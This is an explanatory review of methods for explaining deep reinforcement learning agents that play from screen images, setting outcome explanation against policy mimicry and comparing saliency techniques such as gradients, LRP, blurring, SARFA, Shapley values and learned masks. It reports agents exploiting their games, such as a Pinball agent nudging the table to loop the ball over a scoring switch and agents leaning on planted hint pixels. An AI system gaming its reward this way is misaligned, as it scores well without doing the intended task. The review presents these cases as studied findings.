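# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents that act from images: outcome explanation and policy mimicry

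## What is the difference between explaining a decision and copying a policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. These agents can play video games and steer robots, but what they have learned is stored in a large number of numerical weights, and nobody can work out the strategy by reading them. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the difficulty of verifying and predicting an agent's behaviour often hampers its use in the real world.

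Explainable reinforcement learning tries to address this. Its methods vary widely, but two aims stand out for agents that act from images. Outcome explanation aims to explain a single decision, such as why the agent just moved left. Policy mimicry aims to train a simpler model that behaves as the agent does and that a person can read in full. The two are easy to confuse because a readable copy also provides a reason for every action, but that reason may not be why the agent acted.

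### States, actions and returns

At each step, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a new state. The standard formal model, a Markov decision process, consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, a function that gives the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The policy π is the agent's rule for acting. It maps a state either to one action, π(s) = a, or to a probability for every action, π(a|s).

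The agent's goal is not the next reward but the return, the total it collects over an episode (one game, say), with later rewards usually counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with the Q-values of the best possible policy could play well just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

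Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate Q-values from the screen of an Atari 2600 console. It was the first deep learning model to learn control policies directly from input of that size, and it beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. Later agents score far higher, but the way the 2013 network handles the screen is still the natural place to start, since much of the work on explaining image-based agents uses Atari players with similar designs.

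The console produces images of 210×160 pixels in 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues turned each image grey, shrank it to 110×84 and cropped out an 84×84 square that covers roughly the playing area. They then stacked the last four of these frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, and two different situations can look identical. In practice, this stack of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers serves as the state.

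A convolutional network takes in the stack. Its early layers slide small filters across the image that each respond to a local pattern, such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses over larger areas, and the last layer estimates a Q-value for each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that during training it sometimes picks one at random to explore.

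Training works by comparing each estimate with a slightly better informed one. After the agent has taken action a in state s, received reward r and reached state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all next actions a′,

which is the reward that actually arrived plus the discounted value of the best next move. Nothing in this procedure mentions balls, paddles or bricks. Mnih and colleagues gave the network no hand-designed visual features and no access to the internal state of the game. It had the images, the rewards, the signal that a game was over and the list of possible actions. Other agents output action probabilities instead of Q-values, but their networks too can learn without names for anything on the screen.

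### Why pixels are hard to explain

A model that decides on loans might use a table of applicants in which one of the inputs is income. Income means the same thing in every row, so a person can understand and dispute a rule such as "refuse if income is below 20,000". In Breakout, by contrast, a single pixel near the bottom of the screen, thirty columns from the left, belongs to the paddle in some frames, to the ball in a few, and to the black background in most. A rule that tests this pixel's brightness may therefore describe the network perfectly accurately but still be meaningless to people.

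In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem across machine learning generally. Researchers accept decision trees, rules and linear models as readable, but cannot apply them directly to images. Of the 22 methods the survey lists for explaining a whole model, all but one work only on tables, while four of the seven it lists for explaining a single output are specifically for images. These counts are for classifiers as of 2018. Around the same time, many readable copies of reinforcement learning agents began to appear, including some that take pixels as input.

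Delayed feedback makes an agent's decisions harder to explain than a classifier's. A classifier's answer is immediately right or wrong, but in an Atari game, as Mnih and colleagues point out, feedback on an action may come only after many thousands of steps. The Q-value combines the expected rewards over all those steps into one number. Suppose the network scores "left" at 4.6 and "right" at 3.7. The gap might reflect the danger of losing the ball within the next second, or a better angle on the bricks that earns more points much later. Knowing which pixels raised the Q-value isn't enough to determine which reason applies.

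### Two problems, written as functions

Guidotti and colleagues divide opening a black box into four problems. Model explanation means finding a readable model that mimics the whole black box. Outcome explanation means giving the reasons for one particular output, without explaining the rest of the black box's logic. Model inspection means showing, in a picture or text rather than a readable model, how the black box works inside or how its output responds to its inputs. Transparent design means training a readable model from the start instead of using a black box.

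Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carried most of this scheme over to agents. Stripped of notation, outcome explanation takes a policy and one state, and returns reasons:

explain(π, s) → e

Here e is an account, in terms a human reader can follow, of why π chose the action it did in s. Policy mimicry is model explanation applied to a policy. It takes the policy and a set of states D on which to consult it, and returns another policy:

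mimic(π, D) → π̂

The new policy π̂ is the surrogate, and π is its teacher. The surrogate must choose the same actions as its teacher and belong to a class of models that people can read, such as small decision trees. It accepts any state, so it could play the game without its teacher, which the explanation e cannot do.

The set D is a bigger problem for agents than for classifiers. A classifier usually has a fixed set of examples, whereas an agent's own actions determine which states it meets, so a surrogate that makes a mistake may reach states on which nobody consulted the teacher. Milani and colleagues warn for this reason that surrogates may not be robust in novel situations. Policy mimicry covers both what Vouros calls "mimicking", which only records the agent's interactions with its environment, and "distillation", which draws on the network's internals, though Vouros concedes that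 the literature does not distinguish them clearly.

Guidotti and colleagues define outcome explanation, like policy mimicry, in terms of a readable model that mimics the black box, but for outcome explanation the model only has to be good for the case being explained. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, builds such a model by making small changes to one input, recording how the output changes and fitting a simple model to the results. The two problems therefore differ in scope, since outcome explanation covers one state and policy mimicry covers all the states the agent meets.

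In outcome explanation, an agent's "outcome" is the action its network selects, not what happens next in the game, such as the paddle in Breakout returning or missing the ball. Guidotti and colleagues were writing about classifiers, where the outcome is the label the model outputs. Vouros extends the term to cover a short sequence of actions or a skill, and sometimes uses the clearer name "response explanation". Some methods explain an action by what it leads to. Such an explanation still counts as outcome explanation if it answers why the agent made one particular choice, however much it includes about the rest of the game.

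### Local and global explanation

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning more often distinguish local explanations, which concern one decision, from global explanations, which concern the agent's behaviour as a whole. *TREX* (2026) still presents this distinction as part of the commonly used taxonomy, together with the distinction between intrinsic methods, which build the agent to be readable, and post-hoc methods, which explain it after training.

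Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, equate model explanation with global explanation and outcome explanation with local explanation. *STACHE* (2025) classifies methods for explaining agents in much the same way. Trees and programs that copy a policy are global, while saliency maps (heatmaps over the input image) and counterfactual states (altered versions of a state in which the agent would act differently) are local. The paper also reports the common criticisms that the copies fall short of the original policies and that saliency maps can be unreliable.

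For most purposes, outcome explanation can be treated as local and policy mimicry as global, but there are exceptions. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Vouros reviews, explains a policy globally without copying it into a readable model. It gives an overview of the agent by selecting clips of play around states where a wrong action could greatly reduce future reward. A tree that copies a whole policy also gives a local explanation for any state, since a reader can follow the path from the root to the action. *XDQN* (2023), which trains its readable copy alongside the agent, offers global explanations of the policy and, in specific circumstances, local ones.

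Surveys disagree about where surrogates belong. Milani and colleagues sort methods into three categories: feature importance (what in the current state led to this action), learning process and decision process (which experiences, rewards or dynamics led to the behaviour), and policy level (long-term behaviour). They put tree surrogates under feature importance, with saliency maps. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that these categories overlap. For example, a policy written as a program falls under feature importance, although it also explains the pursuit of long-term goals. They sort methods by the component each one explains, whether that is the agent model, the reward, the state or the task. But this scheme puts tree surrogates and counterfactual states in the same branch, so it does not separate copying a policy from explaining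 a decision either.

The newest of these surveys, Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comes closest to doing so. It covers more than 250 papers, finds no consensus on a taxonomy, and sorts methods by what they explain: the policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. It places surrogates under policy. Saulières grants that they also explain single actions, but argues that the readable policy is the main result and the explanation of an action follows from it. This seems right, because what a method returns is easy to check, while its possible uses are open-ended. The survey also separates surrogates from policies that are readable from the start and don't copy another policy. It lists 54 works on such policies and 34 on surrogates, half of which use decision trees.

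### Agreement and faithfulness

For a surrogate, the obvious test is to compare its choices with the teacher's. Action agreement is the share of tested states in which the two choose the same action:

agreement(π̂, π) = (number of states s in D where π̂(s) = π(s)) ÷ (number of states in D)

Many papers call this fidelity, and Guidotti and colleagues define it similarly, as accuracy measured against the black box's outputs instead of the true answers. Fidelity is easy to compute, but it is also easy to read too much into. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 95% of 1,000 steps still acts differently on 50 of them, and in Breakout one badly timed step can lose the ball. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) therefore separates fidelity from play performance, which compares the surrogate's average return with the network's, and treats play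 performance as the most important measure.

Both measures concern behaviour, whereas faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the agent's network actually relies on. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A readable copy of it might test the shape of the muzzle instead. If every wolf in a set of photographs stood in snow and no husky did, the copy could agree with the classifier every time and still be wrong about how the classifier works. Milani and colleagues make the general point that a surrogate explains the approximation, not the original policy.

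Bodria and colleagues describe a direct test of faithfulness for explanations that score features. The test removes the features that the explanation ranks as important, one after another, records how much the model's performance drops each time, and computes the correlation between the importance scores and the drops. The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a more faithful explanation.

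Terms in this area are used inconsistently. For example, Qing and colleagues use "fidelity" for the distance between an opaque policy and its readable counterpart. When the explanation concerns a decision, they also use it for the change in return after adjusting the agent's actions in the states that the explanation marks as significant. Two papers that both report high fidelity may therefore have measured different things.

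### One frame of Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle at the bottom of the screen to keep batting a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Suppose the ball in the current frame is coming down on the left, and the paddle is a little to the right of it. The network scores moving left at 4.6, staying put at 4.1 and moving right at 3.7 (invented figures), so the agent moves left.

An outcome explanation covers only the agent's decision in this frame. It could be a saliency map, which highlights the ball and the near edge of the paddle. It could be a counterfactual state, which shows the same screen with the ball on the other side of the paddle, where the agent would have gone right. Or it could be a breakdown of where the expected points in the 4.6 and the 4.1 come from. None of these predicts what the agent will do in the next frame, so the user needs a new explanation if the ball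 hits the side wall and changes direction.

A user who wants a surrogate gets the same one for every frame. It might be a very small decision tree that moves the paddle left if the ball is more than three pixels to the left of the paddle's centre, moves it right if the ball is more than three pixels to the right, and otherwise keeps it still. In this frame the tree moves the paddle left, as the agent did. The user can also work out what the tree would do in new frames and see that the bricks do not affect its action.

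Even if the tree agrees with the agent in every frame tested, the network may still take the bricks into account. Someone also had to supply the tree with the positions of the ball and the paddle, which the agent never received. The heatmap marks the ball but doesn't show whether the ball's height, speed or direction affected the decision, and it contains no rule that a user could apply elsewhere.

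The main families of methods fall on the two sides as follows.

| Family of methods | Side | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Outcome explanation | Local |
| Simple models fitted around one state, such as LIME | Outcome explanation | Local |
| Counterfactual states | Outcome explanation | Local |
| Q-values split by type of reward | Outcome explanation | Local |
| Decision-tree surrogates | Policy mimicry | Global, with a local reading for each state |
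| Surrogates in the form of programs, rules or graphs | Policy mimicry | Global |
| Selected clips of play, such as HIGHLIGHTS | Neither | Global |
| Policies readable from the start | Neither (transparent design) | Global, with a local reading for each state |
| Displays of the network's internal activity | Neither (model inspection) | Varies |

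## How do saliency maps show which parts of an image drove an action?

A saliency map shows how much each part of an image affected the agent's output. Researchers can measure this by changing each pixel very slightly, hiding a whole region, dividing the output among the pixels, or searching for the smallest part of the image on which the agent still acts the same way. These methods measure different things, so two maps of the same frame can disagree without either being wrong.

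Most of the methods start from the action scores in the network's last layer, which are Q-values in the Atari player of Mnih and colleagues. Agents that output probabilities first compute raw scores z, or logits, which the softmax function then turns into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(z(a)) ÷ Σ exp(z(b)), summing over all actions b

### Gradients and relevance

A gradient map shows how fast an action's score changes as each pixel changes. Close to the current frame s₀, the Q-value behaves roughly like a linear function of the pixels,

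Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

and the map displays the size of each entry of w. The derivatives of all the action scores together form a matrix called the Jacobian, with a row for each action and a column for each input number. For an agent with four actions and the usual stack of four 84×84 frames, that is 4 × 28,224 entries. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network, computes a row in a single backward pass. Gradient maps are therefore very cheap, but they require access to the network's weights.

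Gradient maps are also hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) argued in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that this is because a gradient describes the change that raises a score fastest, which is usually a faint pattern across many pixels that no real game would display. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) tried plain gradients on several Breakout and Seaquest agents in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* They found so much noise mixed in with the important features that they considered the maps poorly suited to debugging.

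Two variants did better in tests by Rosynski and colleagues. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the layers, gave the steadiest maps. It also helped them find a fault in an agent that was already scoring over 3,000 points. The gradients in one branch of the network were strong but chaotic, and they traced this to two programming errors that the score alone would not have revealed. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps, keeps the positive part and stretches the result to the size of the frame. In Seaquest, it did not highlight the oxygen bar or the divers the agent had collected.

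A pixel's gradient can also differ from its contribution to the score. Suppose a score is 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is a black pixel with value 0 and x₂ is a pixel with value 2. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the map highlights the black pixel, although x₂ contributes the whole score of 2.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. In this example it gives x₁ a relevance of 0 and x₂ a relevance of 2. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, state the general requirement as

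Σ Rₚ = f(x), summing over all pixels p

where f(x) is the network's output and Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p. The method starts with all the relevance at the output and passes it back layer by layer. In the simplest version of the rule, each neuron j divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j. Like a gradient map, this takes one forward and one backward pass.

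Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a network that had learned to play Atari Pinball better than human players. After long training, the relevance was concentrated on a few high-scoring switches, with none on the flippers. They inspected the games and found that the agent moved the ball next to a switch and then nudged the table so that the ball passed back and forth over it indefinitely, which meant it never needed the flippers. This is a strong example because the agent's behaviour confirmed the pattern in the map.

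Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use LRP on game-playing agents in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They prefer it because its maps tend to be sharper than gradient maps and it needs less computation than perturbation methods. They add up the relevance of all the pixels in an object, such as the paddle, average it over 50 labelled frames, and follow it through training, rather than reading single heatmaps. They repeated their key results with gradient and perturbation maps because methods can give different results and there is no correct map to compare them with.

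### Blurring part of the frame

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a change that people could picture. They blurred a small region of the frame and recorded how far the action scores moved. The blurred frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. I is the original frame and A is a copy blurred all over. M is a round mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Only the area around the point therefore loses detail. If the ball is there, its pixels spread out and its exact position becomes uncertain. A grey square would hide the ball too, but it would add edges and a colour of its own, to which the network might react.

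The saliency of the point is half the squared change in the logits:

S = ½ Σ (z(a) − z′(a))², summing over all actions a

Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), and blurring the ball changes them to (1.2, 1.1, 0.5). The changes are −0.8, +0.1 and 0. Their squares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0, which add up to 0.65, and S is half of that, 0.325. Squaring removes the direction of each change. If the blur had produced (2.8, 0.9, 0.5) instead, S would still be 0.325, although the agent would favour left more strongly than before the blur.

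Greydanus and colleagues computed S at every fifth pixel in each direction and upsampled to fill in the rest. For their 80×80 frames, this takes 256 blurred copies, each passed through the network. The method needs only the scores, not the weights or gradients. Their agents had a memory that carried information from earlier frames, but the blur affected only the current frame, so an object whose path was already in memory might barely show up in the map.

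The agents also output V, an estimate of the expected return from the current state. Half the squared change in V gives a separate map. In one Breakout game, this map was fairly inactive until the agent began tunnelling through the bricks, then highlighted the far left of the wall for about 70 frames.

The researchers studied a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism and had overfitted to its opponent. The map is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) concluded from their own tests that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining.

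### Planting a hint in the frame

Greydanus and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew what the map should show. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to encode an expert agent's most likely action, then trained networks to predict the expert's choices from these frames. A network could do this from the hint pixels alone. They trained control networks the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels, so these networks had to use the game itself.

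After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the agents with real hints from the controls by watching them play. But the saliency maps clearly differed in all three games, with high saliency on the hint pixels only for the agents with real hints.

This is good evidence that blurring can expose an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. But the test was easy, because the hints were in a fixed place away from the action and gave away the answer on their own. A method could pass it and still fail to separate a ball from a paddle a few pixels away, or to rank several cues that the agent combines. The evidence is also limited to example frames, with no measurement of how often the maps were right.

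### Removing whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, argued that people cannot make much sense of individual pixels, and scored objects instead. Their program finds objects by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of, say, a ghost across the frame to see where it fits. It then paints over the object in the background colour and recomputes the Q-value of the chosen action:

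w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

Unlike the blur score, w can be positive or negative. Suppose, with invented figures, that painting over a cherry in Ms. Pac-Man lowers the Q-value from 5.0 to 4.2. The cherry then gets +0.8, and Iyer and colleagues call it a "good" object. If painting over a ghost raises the Q-value from 5.0 to 6.5, the ghost gets −1.5 and is a "bad" object. They say the method requires two passes through the network per object, though the Q-value of the untouched frame only has to be computed once. The user must supply a template for every type of object, and anything without a template cannot appear on the map.

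A large w does not always explain the choice of action. For example, a ghost that lowers the Q-value of every move equally would get a strongly negative score without giving the agent a reason to prefer any move.

### Counting only what favours the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps Black's queen and rook with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of the whole position, so both the blur-style score and the object score highlight it. The paper's alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), hides one feature at a time, such as a chess piece or a region of an Atari frame, and combines a measure of specificity with a measure of relevance.

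The first measures specificity. SARFA applies the softmax to the Q-values before and after hiding the feature, and takes the drop in the share of the chosen action â:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If all the Q-values fall by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0.

The second measures relevance. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies the softmax to the remaining ones, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the results after and before. D is 0 if the other actions keep their relative standing, and grows as they shift. SARFA converts it to K = 1 ÷ (1 + D), which is close to 1 when little has changed. The final score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low:

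S = 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp)

In the earlier example, blurring the ball turned (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) into (1.2, 1.1, 0.5). This lowers the share of "left" from 0.629 to 0.416, so Δp = 0.212. The other two actions hardly shift relative to each other, so K = 0.999 and S = 0.35. The next table gives all three scores for this case and three other invented ones, treating the numbers as logits or Q-values as each method requires.

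| Effect of hiding the region | New scores (left, stay, right) | Blur score | Object score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly lowers "left" | 1.2, 1.1, 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Lowers all three by 1 | 1.0, 0.0, −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Swaps "stay" and "right" | 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises "right" by 2.5 | 2.0, 1.0, 3.0 | 3.125 | 0 | 0.48 |

The region that lowers all the logits equally gets a much higher blur score than the ball, but a SARFA score of 0. SARFA is more useful here, because such a drop leaves the agent's action probabilities unchanged. The disagreement depends on computing the blur score from logits, since Puri and colleagues write the Greydanus blur score in terms of the policy's probabilities, and that version would also be 0. When "stay" and "right" swap places, however, the two methods disagree even if the blur score uses probabilities.

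The last row is more of a problem for SARFA. Hiding the region leaves the score for "left" unchanged but makes "right" the better move. Puri and colleagues hold that a feature like this should not be salient, yet their formula gives it 0.48, more than the ball. This happens because the share of "left" falls sharply and K only reduces the result from 0.55. It is debatable whether this is a flaw, since a feature that makes "right" a bad move is arguably a reason to go left.

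To compare the methods automatically, Puri and colleagues had three strong chess players mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated the marked pieces from the rest with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It did better than both older methods. But this comparison measures agreement with expert players, and Stockfish may have relied on something else. Puri and colleagues also note that SARFA cannot show the importance of an empty square, because there is nothing to remove, and that it ignores dependencies between features.

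### Shapley values

Dependencies between features matter most when cues are redundant. Suppose a frame contains two signals, and either is enough to make the agent go left. Hiding one changes nothing, so every method that hides one feature at a time gives both a score of zero.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by testing a feature in combination with every possible set of other features. With n features in a set N, the value of feature i is

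φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over all sets S that leave out i

where v(S) is the agent's output when only the features in S are available. This amounts to revealing the features one by one in every possible order and averaging how much i adds when its turn comes. With the two redundant signals, v is 0 when neither is available and 1 otherwise. Each signal adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets ½. The values always add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none.

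Shapley values are difficult to compute exactly because even a frame of only 256 regions has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, sets of regions. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* that the exact computation is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate the values.

The other difficulty is deciding how to remove a pixel. The network needs a number in every position, so something has to replace the removed pixel's value. In many Atari games the background is black, so turning the ball black produces a frame with no ball rather than one in which the ball's position is unknown. Using an average colour produces a smudge that never occurs in the game, and using pixels from other frames might produce two balls. The choice of replacement changes v, and therefore the Shapley values.

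*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced SVERL, a framework that measures a feature's contribution without producing impossible images. To remove a feature, SVERL averages the agent's action probabilities over all the states that match the remaining features, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. It can measure how much a feature contributes to the agent's performance as well as to its choice of action. In 2025 the same researchers published a broader version that explains the agent's behaviour, the outcomes it achieves and its predictions of return separately, since a feature can matter for one of these and not for another.

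This is much harder to apply to raw images. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, object that SVERL assumes knowledge of how the environment moves from state to state, which is unrealistic in practice. Also, few of the frames an agent has seen will exactly match the current one on a couple of hundred regions, so there may be almost nothing to average.

### Training a network to draw the map

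Another way to handle combinations of features is to train a second network that produces the whole map, or mask, at once. Some agents have attention layers that generate a map as they play, but a learned mask can explain an agent that has already been trained.

SSINet, the method of Shi and colleagues, outputs a mask m(s) with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the frame by the mask darkens everything the mask leaves out. The training has two aims: the agent should act on the masked frame as it did on the original, and the mask should keep as little as possible. The loss is

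L = Σ ½‖π(m(s) ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m(s)‖₁

where the last term adds up the mask's values and α sets how strongly to penalise a large mask. The agent stays fixed throughout. SSINet reuses the agent's own early layers to read the frame, and only the part that draws the mask learns, from 50,000 examples of the agent's play.

SSINet hides parts of an image by darkening them, so it cannot hide something that is already black. In the game Tennis an important feature is black, so Shi and colleagues had to brighten every pixel slightly first. They also tested SSINet in Duckietown, a driving simulator, where the agent earned higher returns with masked frames than with the original ones on nine of ten maps. That suggests the masks removed distractions, but it also means the agent behaved differently with them, which is a drawback in an explanation of its original decisions.

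Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, question the aim of matching actions. A car that steers left by 0.12 and one that steers left by 0.15 may both avoid the same collision and earn the same reward. A mask that has to reproduce the exact number may highlight details that make no difference to driving. Their method therefore looks for a mask under which the agent earns the same reward:

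maximise −(R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(m(s) ⊙ s)))² − α‖m(s)‖₁

The game's reward function R is a black box, so there is no gradient from the reward back to the action. Yang and colleagues therefore train the mask with reinforcement learning, which doesn't need that gradient. Another version of their method matches the total reward over several steps.

Both papers evaluate maps by training policies that can see only the pixels a map has kept. These are the average returns over five runs:

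| Game | Reward consistency | SSINet | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The learned masks clearly keep more of the information a player needs. The two differ little from each other. The figures for the three older methods are identical in both papers, so Yang and colleagues probably did not rerun them. The test measures whether the highlighted pixels are enough to learn the game, which is not quite the same as whether the original agent used them.

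In Duckietown, SSINet highlighted all three lines on the road, while the reward-based mask mostly highlighted only the white line on the right. Yang and colleagues then deleted the lines one at a time. The agent drove about as well without the yellow centre line, slightly worse without the left line, and much worse without the right line. They conclude that the yellow line is redundant and that matching the agent's actions produces false attention.

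In Yang and colleagues' experiments, deleting the yellow line made it harder for the masked agent to reproduce the original actions, and adding more yellow lines made it easier. The line therefore seems to affect exactly how the agent steers, even if it has little effect on the reward. SSINet's map could be the better one for someone who wants to know what the network responds to. Yang and colleagues grant that matching actions helps users predict what an agent will do, and suggest that the two approaches complement each other.

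VisionMask, the method of Zuo and colleagues, returns to matching actions but draws a separate mask for every action. It replaces the hidden pixels with a background value instead of darkening them. Write z(i, j) for the score of action j on the frame masked for action i. If the agent chose a out of K actions, the main part of the loss is

L = −(1/K) [ log( exp z(a, a) ÷ Σ exp z(a, i) ) + log( exp z(a, a) ÷ Σ exp z(i, a) ) ], with both sums over all actions i

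The first term is small when the mask for action *a* makes the agent choose *a* over the other actions. The second is small when *a* scores higher under its own mask than under the masks for other actions. The third pushes the agent towards equal probabilities for all actions when it sees only what a mask left out, and the fourth keeps the masks near a set size.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments, including Super Mario Bros, three Atari games and a driving simulator. The simplest measure was how often the agent chose the same action on the masked frame as on the original. VisionMask scored between 87.8% and 99.6%, the highest of the six methods in every environment. The blur method scored only 16.9% in Super Mario Bros and 27.4% in Enduro, and SARFA's scores were about as low.

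That measure strongly favours VisionMask, because its training rewards nearly the same thing, whereas Greydanus and Puri did not design their scores to work as masks. Two other measures are fairer because they use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Insertion adds pixels to an empty frame, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the probability of the chosen action rises. Deletion removes pixels in the same order and records how quickly that probability falls. VisionMask was best on insertion in every environment and on deletion in all but Super Mario Bros, though often by a small margin. On insertion, it scored 25.8 against 25.6 for SARFA in the driving simulator, and 67.6 against 49.0 for the next best method in Super Mario Bros.

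The methods also differ in what a user needs to run them, which may settle the choice before accuracy does.

| Method | Needs | Work for each frame | What a highlighted region means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Network weights | One forward and one backward pass | Tiny changes here would alter the score most |
| LRP | Network weights | One forward and one backward pass | This region contributed much of the score |
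| Blur score | Action scores | 257 passes for an 80×80 frame | Blurring this changes the scores, in either direction |
| Object saliency | Q-values and object templates | One pass per object, plus one | Removing this object changes the chosen action's Q-value |
| SARFA | Q-values | One pass per feature, plus one | Hiding this weakens the chosen action relative to the others |
| Shapley values | Outputs and a rule for removing features | Up to 2ⁿ passes for n features | This raises the output on average, across all combinations |
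| SSINet, VisionMask | Gradients through the agent and a trained mask network | One pass of the mask network | The agent acts much the same when it sees little else |
| Reward consistency | The same, plus rewards from the environment | One pass of the mask network | The agent earns much the same reward when it sees little else |

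## Do saliency maps show what the agent really relies on?

A saliency map can mislead in two ways. It may highlight pixels that hardly affect the agent's choice, or people may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate map. For example, someone may see a gap in the bricks highlighted and conclude that the agent is aiming at it. The best-known criticism of these maps mostly concerns wrong conclusions, while later automatic tests check whether the maps are accurate.

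### What researchers concluded from the maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited work on gradient, blur, object or attention maps. Eleven used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with any further experiment.

The researchers tested two of the three claims by changing the game. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet next to a path it had taken in training, and the agent went past without eating it. A Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left, which worked well against a triangular formation. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface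 for air. To test this, researchers ran the game several more times and found that the agent usually died of suffocation, not in collisions.

Most of the other claims had no such support. For example, one paper says a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what could show this to be false. The list also includes the suggestion by Greydanus and colleagues that their Pong agent exploits the game's determinism, which is testable but which they did not test.

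Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a form that an experiment can contradict:

{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

In Breakout, one might claim that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and so moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If that is true, the agent should respond in much the same way to a tunnel elsewhere.

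### Changing the game instead of the pixels

An Atari game keeps a hidden state, which includes the position of the ball and the bricks that remain, and draws each frame from it by a fixed procedure F:

pixels = F(game state)

During training, the network receives only frames that F has drawn. Blurring the area around the ball produces a frame with one smudge among sharp bricks, which F would not draw from any state. The network still outputs action scores, because it accepts any input of the right format, but it was never trained to score such frames sensibly. A large change in the scores could mean that the ball matters, or just that the network reacts strangely to smudges.

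Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

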